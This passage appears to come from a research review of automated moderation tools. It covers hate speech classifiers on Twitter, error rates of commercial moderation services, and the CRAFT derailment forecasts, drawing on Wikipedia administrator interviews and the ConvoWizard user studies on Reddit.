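Weak classifiers can also be useful on much larger platforms, if enough people review what they find. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) studied public tweets from one day in September 2022, just before Twitter changed owners. They sampled 540,000 tweets, covering eight languages and four countries where most tweets were in English, and had three native speakers label each one. On average across the eight languages, 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful under Twitter's policy. Five months later, about 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still online.

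The researchers then tested whether software could have removed the hateful tweets automatically. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which has since been superseded, caught many of the hateful tweets but with very low precision. The largest source of false alarms was offensive language that didn't attack a protected group, which made up 38 percent of the tweets with the highest scores. Other false alarms came from people who quoted hate speech without endorsing it.

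The best conventional tweet classifier in each language had an average precision of between 2 percent (Turkish) and 31 percent (French), with 11 percent in English. CRAFT scored 70 percent on nearly the same measure, but random guessing would have scored 50 percent on its balanced test set and only about 0.2 percent on the English tweets. The tweet classifiers are therefore much better at their task than CRAFT is at its own, although their published scores are far lower.

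They are best at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 percent with the highest scores. Based on averages across languages, a reviewer who read only those would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in about 345 when reading at random. That is a likelihood ratio of about 16, close to that of ORES's English damage model and about nine times CRAFT's.

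Tonneau and colleagues used these rankings to simulate how many reviewers Twitter would have needed. They ordered tweets by a combination of the hate score and the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes, so that reviewers would see the most widely read hate first. Each simulated reviewer handled 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day. They measured how much of users' engagement with hateful tweets the reviewers could have prevented.

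Assuming that 31 percent of moderators' work concerned hate speech, review by the staff the company reported in 2023 would have prevented about a quarter of this engagement on average. The reduction would have been substantial in English, French and German but close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. The table shows the staff and cost needed to do better in all eight languages.

| Goal | Reviewers per tweet | Moderators needed | Share of Twitter's 2021 revenue |
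|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 1 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 3 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 5.5% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 16.6% |

Preventing engagement with hateful tweets takes less work than finding every one, because few of them get much attention. Two thirds had no engagement in the first ten minutes, and 11 percent of all hateful tweets accounted for 80 percent of the engagement. A tool for talk pages could likewise rank conversations by the likely harm of an attack as well as its probability. A dispute among twenty editors might then rank above a dispute between two that is slightly more likely to lead to an attack.

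The simulation is optimistic in some respects. It assumes that reviewers remove every hateful tweet they see, and do so before anyone else reads it. It also ranks tweets by their early engagement and then counts that engagement as prevented, although in reality it would already have happened. The simulation is less optimistic in assigning three reviewers to every tweet, which is probably more than platforms use.

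Because the simulated reviewers never make mistakes, the results don't measure over-trust. They do show that the value of a ranking depends heavily on how many people are available to read it. A company can pay for more reviewers, but Wikipedia's administrators are volunteers, so a derailment tool for them has to work with whatever time they choose to give.

### Uneven errors in commercial services

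Many websites buy moderation scores from outside companies instead of building their own models. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five such services in 2024 with more than five million queries. The four test collections each had roughly equal amounts of hateful and harmless text. The table gives the error rates for two of these collections. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments with open hostility, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on stereotypes and implied bias.

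| Service | Open hate: harmless texts flagged | Open hate: hateful texts missed | Implied hate: harmless texts flagged | Implied hate: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
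| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

No single error rate describes any of these services. Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw, wrongly flagged 3.3 percent of the harmless texts in one collection but 21.8 percent in the other. Every service missed a larger share of the implied hate than of the open hate, and the gap was wide for all but Microsoft's. This is a bad sign for derailment forecasts, since the conversations CRAFT has to judge contain little open hostility.

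Errors also differed depending on which group a text was about. In a collection of mostly machine-written statements, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. On Civil Comments, Perspective ranked hateful texts above harmless ones 98 percent of the time for texts about Latin Americans but 86 percent of the time for texts about LGBTQIA+ people, compared with 50 percent by chance.

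Hartmann and colleagues traced many of the false alarms to words that name a group, such as "black". The services treated these words as signs of hate, so they flagged posts in which people objected to prejudice or used a reclaimed slur for themselves. Websites that rely on such scores may silence some of the people they mean to protect. Human review would help only if reviewers were willing to overrule the score.

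Some of the errors come from the choice of threshold. The services often ranked texts better than their accuracy at a fixed threshold would suggest, so a website could reduce the errors by setting its own. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that the companies give customers more guidance on choosing thresholds and disclose more about the limitations of their models.

These services are widely used. Perspective alone handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, and its customers included the New York Times. But popularity is weak evidence that a tool works equally well for everyone. Researchers could check whether CRAFT raises false alarms more often in discussions about particular groups. Pairing conversations from the same talk page should have discouraged CRAFT from associating those groups with conflict, but it doesn't guarantee that CRAFT learned no such associations.

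### Error rates that platforms publish

Platforms' own figures may not be comparable. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break them down by official EU language. But the Act itself doesn't define the indicators, and "error rate" can mean several things.

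CRAFT's false-alarm rate could mean any of three figures. In the 2019 test, CRAFT flagged 44 percent of calm conversations, and 36 percent of its alerts were false. If 1 percent of conversations derailed, 98 percent of its alerts would be false.

Another possible measure is the share of automatic decisions that a platform reverses after an appeal. This figure leaves out mistaken decisions that nobody appeals and harmful posts that the software missed. It would also tend to be low for a platform that made appeals difficult. Disputed reversals on Wikipedia have a similar weakness, but researchers can inspect the individual edits there. A fair comparison of two platforms would need a random sample of posts from each, labelled by people who had not seen the software's decisions.

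### A forecast addressed to users

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, uses software that forecasts derailment, which Li described in 2022. When the software predicts that a discussion may become heated, it reminds users who are about to join in to keep the conversation constructive. Of the tools compared here, it is the closest to CRAFT in what it predicts, since ORES and the hate speech classifiers assess what people have already written.

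The reminder goes to the person writing the comment, not to a moderator, as with ConvoWizard on Reddit. False alarms therefore take none of a moderator's time, so a forecast too inaccurate for moderators could still be good enough for reminding commenters.

Nextdoor could test its reminder by showing it to a random half of the users who would normally get it, then comparing how often the two groups' discussions turned hostile. Even if the reminder clearly worked, that would not show that a ranked list helps moderators.

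## What moderators and users say about such tools

Nobody seems to have published records of moderators using derailment forecasts in their everyday work, so the closest evidence is what people said after trying them. Schluger and colleagues let Wikipedia administrators use the CRAFT prototype during interviews, and Chang and colleagues surveyed ChangeMyView members who had used ConvoWizard for a month. Both groups of users were fairly positive, but neither group learned how often the forecasts came true.

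### The interviews with Wikipedia administrators

Schluger and colleagues found their nine administrators by snowball sampling, in which each participant recommends others. This is a practical way to find people who have no official title, but people tend to recommend colleagues who think like them. One participant said they preferred to talk to people, but that some administrators take the job because they want to police behaviour. If the referrals mostly led to administrators who prefer talking, the interviews would overstate how much administrators in general want a tool for intervening early. Schluger and colleagues acknowledge that they may have reached only one branch of Wikipedia's moderators.

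Each interview took about an hour on Zoom. The first half was about how the administrators already worked, and in the second half they used the prototype on live discussions. The prototype followed the talk pages for Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump, Kim Jong-un and global warming, and two pages about Covid-19.

The prototype had two screens. The main screen showed the ranked list of conversations. Clicking on a conversation opened the second screen, which showed every comment with its author, the time, and the risk score at that point in the conversation. An administrator could therefore see where the model's estimate had jumped.

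All nine liked the idea of finding conversations that were highly likely to derail and monitoring them. Five described how the score and the arrow showing its latest change would help them do this. One would open a conversation if its score was rising and probably skip it if the score was falling. Another would pick the conversations with the highest scores, because the ranking seemed "somewhat accurate".

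The example list that Schluger and colleagues print suggests that a ranking might help administrators find risky conversations whose topics seem harmless. The conversation ranked riskiest, with a score of 0.776, was about how to spell Korean names in the Latin alphabet, which few administrators would think to check. The next had a childish insult about Trump as its heading, which administrators could notice without a forecast. Schluger and colleagues don't report how either conversation ended.

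Three administrators also wanted to know how old each conversation was. One of them considered a discussion dead and not worth opening after two or three days without a comment. The prototype already left out most dead conversations, but the display didn't make this clear.

A related complaint was that some high scores belonged to discussions that were about to end. The administrator who expected an editor to "rage quit" was one of several who disagreed with a final score for this reason. The disagreement follows from how CRAFT works. It estimates the chance that the next comment will be an attack, and in its training data there always was a next comment. The chance that a live discussion will produce an attack is lower, because somebody has to reply first:

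P(attack next) = P(someone replies) × P(the reply is an attack)

If a discussion has a 60 percent chance of turning nasty with the next reply but only a 30 percent chance of getting one, the risk that it turns nasty is 18 percent. A ranking that accounted for the time since the last comment would probably be more useful to administrators, even with the same forecasting model.

### Why agreement with intuition is weak evidence

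Schluger and colleagues also checked whether CRAFT's scores matched the administrators' own judgment. They chose conversations from different positions in the ranking and showed them without scores. The administrators said how likely each was to derail, then saw the scores and answered the same questions again. Overall, they said the scores matched their first impressions, but Schluger and colleagues don't report how often.

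Asking the administrators for a judgement before revealing the score kept the score from influencing their first answer. But they then judged for themselves how well the score matched that answer, while talking to the people who had built the tool, and most people are polite in that situation. A score of 0.5 could also fit many impressions.

Even an exact measure of agreement would be weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose an administrator's forecasts are right 70 percent of the time and the model agrees with 90 percent of them. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The model's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 60 percent, if the administrator is right in every disagreement, to 80 percent, if the model is. High agreement shows that the model is about as accurate as the administrator, whose own accuracy nobody measured.

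The nine administrators disagreed about how widely they could predict derailment. Four thought they could confidently do it anywhere on Wikipedia, four only in very specific contexts, and one only on a handful of topics among people they knew. When Kim and colleagues tested volunteers on ChangeMyView conversations, 62 percent of the volunteers' first-round forecasts were right. Experienced administrators may do better, but their confidence doesn't show how accurate they are.

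A model that roughly agrees with an administrator can be useful even if its judgment is no better than theirs. An administrator can't read every discussion, and the model could find discussions that may need attention in places the administrator never visits. But it would have to agree with the administrator on thousands of dull conversations as well as on a few chosen examples, and the interviews didn't test that.

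People may also trust a tool too much after its scores have matched their own reading several times, and so rely on it for conversations they haven't read. The administrator who would pick the highest scores reached that view in less than an hour, without seeing whether any forecast came true. The laboratory experiments on over-trust suggest that people's stated attitudes are a poor guide to how much they will rely on a tool, since teachers who said they distrusted AI still followed its wrong grades.

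### What administrators would let a forecast decide

One administrator would trust a browser plug-in that highlighted a heated discussion and suggested having a look, but was much less inclined to trust one that told them to block somebody. Schluger and colleagues treat this caution as typical of moderators, though they quote only this person on it. It is consistent with Wikipedia's rules, which don't allow a block before an offence.

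The interview script asks about forecasts that come true 20, 50 or 80 percent of the time, to find out how accurate a forecast would have to be before administrators acted on it. It also asks what they would do if they knew for sure that a conversation would derail, how often their own predictions are right, and whether they would rather miss some rule-breaking comments or remove some harmless ones.

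Schluger and colleagues did not publish the answers to their questions about the three levels, or any estimates by the administrators of their own accuracy. Those answers would have given a rough standard for judging CRAFT without comparing it to ORES. The enthusiasm reported in the paper is for monitoring conversations that are highly likely to derail, and few of the conversations CRAFT would flag on ordinary talk pages fit that description.

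### Interventions that backfire

Administrators described three ways of stepping in early. They may join the discussion as an ordinary participant and steer it back to the article, leave a single neutral comment that addresses each side's concerns, or post a reminder of the rules. Joining takes knowledge of the subject and continued attention, while a single comment takes the same knowledge but less time. A reminder can be nearly the same in every discussion, so it is the only one an administrator could post based only on a forecast.

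An administrator's public intervention is especially likely to sound like a threat, since editors tend to expect sanctions when an administrator turns up. One administrator who had mostly given up on public interventions sometimes writes privately to someone they know in the discussion, to hear what is going on. A risk score can't supply that relationship. If a tool led administrators to visit many more discussions among strangers, their visits might work less well on average than they do now.

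### Provokers, profiles and chilling effects

Several administrators wanted to know why a conversation was likely to derail, down to the comment that would set it off. They don't want to treat someone who loses their temper the same way as the person who goaded them. A particularly difficult case is what Wikipedians call "civil POV (point of view) pushing", in which someone stays polite and follows the rules but keeps pressing the same opinion until everyone else is tired of arguing. If somebody finally swears at that person, an administrator may impose a milder sanction because of the provocation.

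CRAFT can't make this distinction. It learns which patterns of comments tend to come before attacks, but not what causes the attacks, and its score describes the conversation as a whole. The comment-by-comment screen could even mislead a moderator, because the score may jump when an exasperated editor writes something sharp, even if the trouble began with ten courteous comments from someone else. Schluger and colleagues conclude that tools like theirs are unsuitable for assigning blame.

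Five of the nine administrators also wanted information about the people in a discussion, such as their usernames, how long they had been on Wikipedia, or what they had done before. Four of the nine said they already forecast trouble solely from such information and from features of the discussion, such as its topic or the number of participants. One suggested a summary of how each person's comments usually score, but admitted this was "Big Brother territory".

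Such a summary would be unfair even if CRAFT were fairly accurate. Each comment's score also reflects the comments before it, so an editor who often joined heated disputes to calm them down could end up with a worse record than one who started a few quarrels. Averaging over many comments would cancel out random errors but not systematic ones. If the model tended to score some group's writing too high, members of that group would have high averages that looked reliable because they were based on many comments. Schluger and colleagues warn that the errors of such models tend to affect marginalised groups most, which is one reason they want any such tool to discourage profiling.

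Schluger and colleagues also worry that wrong forecasts could make people speak less freely. Chang and colleagues add that people disagree about what counts as civil, especially on contentious subjects. A tool that treats angry disagreement as a problem could discourage people from disagreeing at all, and might silence some groups more than others. Neither study was designed to measure this, but the Reddit one contains a small example of such harm. On a forum that exists to change people's views, one ConvoWizard user kept rewording replies until the warning colour went away, and later judged the results "too wishy-washy to change anyone's view".

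### ConvoWizard's effect on what people wrote

ConvoWizard gave two kinds of feedback. When someone clicked "reply", it showed whether the existing discussion seemed tense. While they typed, it sent the draft to CRAFT every five seconds and showed whether posting it would raise or lower the tension.

Chang and colleagues planned the study with ChangeMyView's moderators, who announced it on the forum. In the first phase, people used the tool for 30 days and then filled in a survey, for which they got a $20 gift card. The 47 people who finished this phase had been active on the forum for an average of three years. Fourteen people completed the second phase, a 60-day randomised experiment. Whenever one of them replied under a post, the tool randomly either showed its feedback or stayed hidden while still recording the draft.

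The researchers then formed 334 pairs of replies. Each pair had one reply written with feedback and one written without, both by the same person and from discussions with similar risk scores. In the table, a discussion counts as tense if its score was high enough for a warning.

| | Tense, tool hidden | Tense, tool shown | Calm, tool hidden | Calm, tool shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drafting time | 174 seconds | 190 seconds | 124 seconds | 133 seconds |
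| Replies in a formal style | 81.8% | 87.1% | 92.8% | 92.1% |
| Sentences that are questions | 15.3% | 20.4% | 11.6% | 14.3% |
| Correlation of risk score with time spent drafting | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.06 |

In tense discussions, people took about 9 percent longer over a reply when they saw the feedback. They also wrote more formally and asked more questions. By CRAFT's own estimate, drafts in these discussions became slightly riskier as people worked on them without the feedback and slightly less risky with it (last row).

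Chang and colleagues call these effects small and preliminary. They point out that the differences in time, formality and questions were statistically significant only in tense discussions, as one would expect if the warnings caused them. But drafting time also rose by about 7 percent in calm discussions, close to the 9 percent in tense ones, and the two effects don't necessarily differ just because only one was significant. Calm discussions are also an imperfect comparison, because the tool could still warn people there about their own drafts. Because so few people took part, the 668 replies are far from independent.

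The fall in the risk score shows that people responded to the tool, but not that they calmed anyone down, because CRAFT produced both the warnings and the measurements. People could lower the score by avoiding words they thought set off the tool, and some said they did. Chang and colleagues didn't measure whether the discussions stayed civil and left this to later research.

### What ConvoWizard's users thought of it

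In the survey, 29 of 47 users said that unwarranted warnings about their drafts happened "sometimes" (20 people), "often" (6) or "very often" (3). This is the source of the survey's most quoted result, that 62 percent of users called false positives a common issue, which Kim and colleagues repeat as a reason for their own work on reducing false alarms. Only 9 users chose "often" or "very often", so the problem was milder than the quoted result suggests.

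The table compares the users' answers about the two kinds of feedback.

| Users' answers (47 people) | Feedback on the existing discussion | Feedback on their own draft |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is better than me at judging tension | 9 | 9 |
| About the same | 16 | 23 |
| The tool is worse than me | 22 | 15 |
| Unwarranted warnings at least sometimes | 29 | 29 |
| Missed tension at least sometimes | 15 | 16 |

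These answers record users' impressions, not the tool's error rate. A user who saw a warning and thought "this isn't tense" may have been wrong, and few would have gone back to check. Twelve of the 47 didn't remember the feedback on their drafts ever changing, so false alarms were presumably more common among those who saw warnings.

Chang and colleagues emphasise that 68 percent of users thought the tool at least as good as their own intuition at judging drafts. For existing discussions, which are what a moderator would want judged, the figure was 53 percent, and more than twice as many people thought the tool worse than their own intuition as thought it better. Eighteen people found the feedback on drafts more helpful, while seven preferred the feedback on discussions, which is the part of ConvoWizard that most resembles the Wikipedia prototype.

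Many users still wanted such a tool. Of the 35 who remembered the feedback on their drafts changing, 27 found it at least somewhat useful, and 19 said it had stopped them from posting something they might have regretted. Of all 47 users, 25 preferred forecasts to a tool that detects existing incivility, and only 5 preferred the detector. Users most often asked for explanations of the warnings. Eighteen wanted the tool to catch more tension and 17 wanted fewer false alarms, so a stricter threshold might not have pleased them.

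Some complaints were specific enough to act on. One user found that discussions about a particular slur always turned red, and that the tool treated quoted words as the user's own. Another said the tool detected obvious things but missed sarcasm and curtness, which are often the first signs of trouble. A third usually knew a conversation was getting nasty and posted anyway, so they learned nothing new from a warning.

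### What self-reports can't show

Interviews and surveys are a good way to find out whether a tool fits people's work, which features it lacks and what would make them refuse to use it. A benchmark would not have revealed that administrators want to know a discussion's age, or that some of them would like to profile editors. But people can't report how many derailments a tool helped them prevent, because they never see what would have happened without it. They also may not notice that they have started to rely on it.

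People may also like a tool that has no measurable effect. Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia* describes an interactive tutorial for newcomers that got very positive feedback in a survey, but the researchers found no significant change in newcomers' contributions afterwards. People may also dislike a useful tool if it is irritating.

Moderators also cannot learn in an hour how often the forecasts come true, because few of the listed conversations will derail and the attacks may come days after the interview. Tran and colleagues cite the prototype as a case in which forecasts have been used to alert moderators, which is true only in that nine moderators tried it while researchers watched.

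### The missing longer study

Schluger and colleagues asked for a longer study that would cover a broad selection of discussions and examine how the model's errors influence moderators. They suggested running it in a sandbox, where mistakes wouldn't disturb the rest of Wikipedia. No such study seems to have appeared.

The closest study is a trial that the same group planned with Wikipedia editors. According to Cornell University's project page, *ConvoWizard*, recruitment was due to begin in June 2023. Participants would use a Wikipedia version of the browser extension for at least two months and answer surveys before and after. The page lists the results only as "TBD!", and Chang's list of publications, which runs to 2025, has no paper on the trial. Any results would concern people writing replies, not moderators choosing which discussions to read. In 2026, Kim and colleagues still thought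 careful user studies were necessary before anyone deployed such forecasts.

One likely reason for the gap is that a study would need far more conversations than the 78 in the prototype's example list. Suppose researchers showed moderators the risk scores for a random half of conversations and hid the rest. If 4 percent of conversations derailed without scores and 3 percent with them, the study would need about 5,300 conversations in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If only 1 percent derailed without scores, detecting the same proportional reduction would take about 22,000 in each half.

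Counting attacks might not be enough for administrators, either. One said that when a conversation deteriorates, they care about the article and the atmosphere on Wikipedia, not about keeping the thread going. A study that addressed these concerns would also track whether the editors involved stayed and settled their dispute about the article.

Large trials with volunteer moderators are possible if a platform helps. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes an experiment across many Reddit communities with a tool that applies moderators' own rules while people write their posts. The researchers tracked how many people began a post and what moderators had to do afterwards. Reddit employees recruited some of the communities and helped their moderators learn the tool and sometimes improve their rules. A trial of derailment forecasts would probably need similar help from the Wikimedia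 Foundation, and enough administrators willing to work for months with half of the scores hidden.
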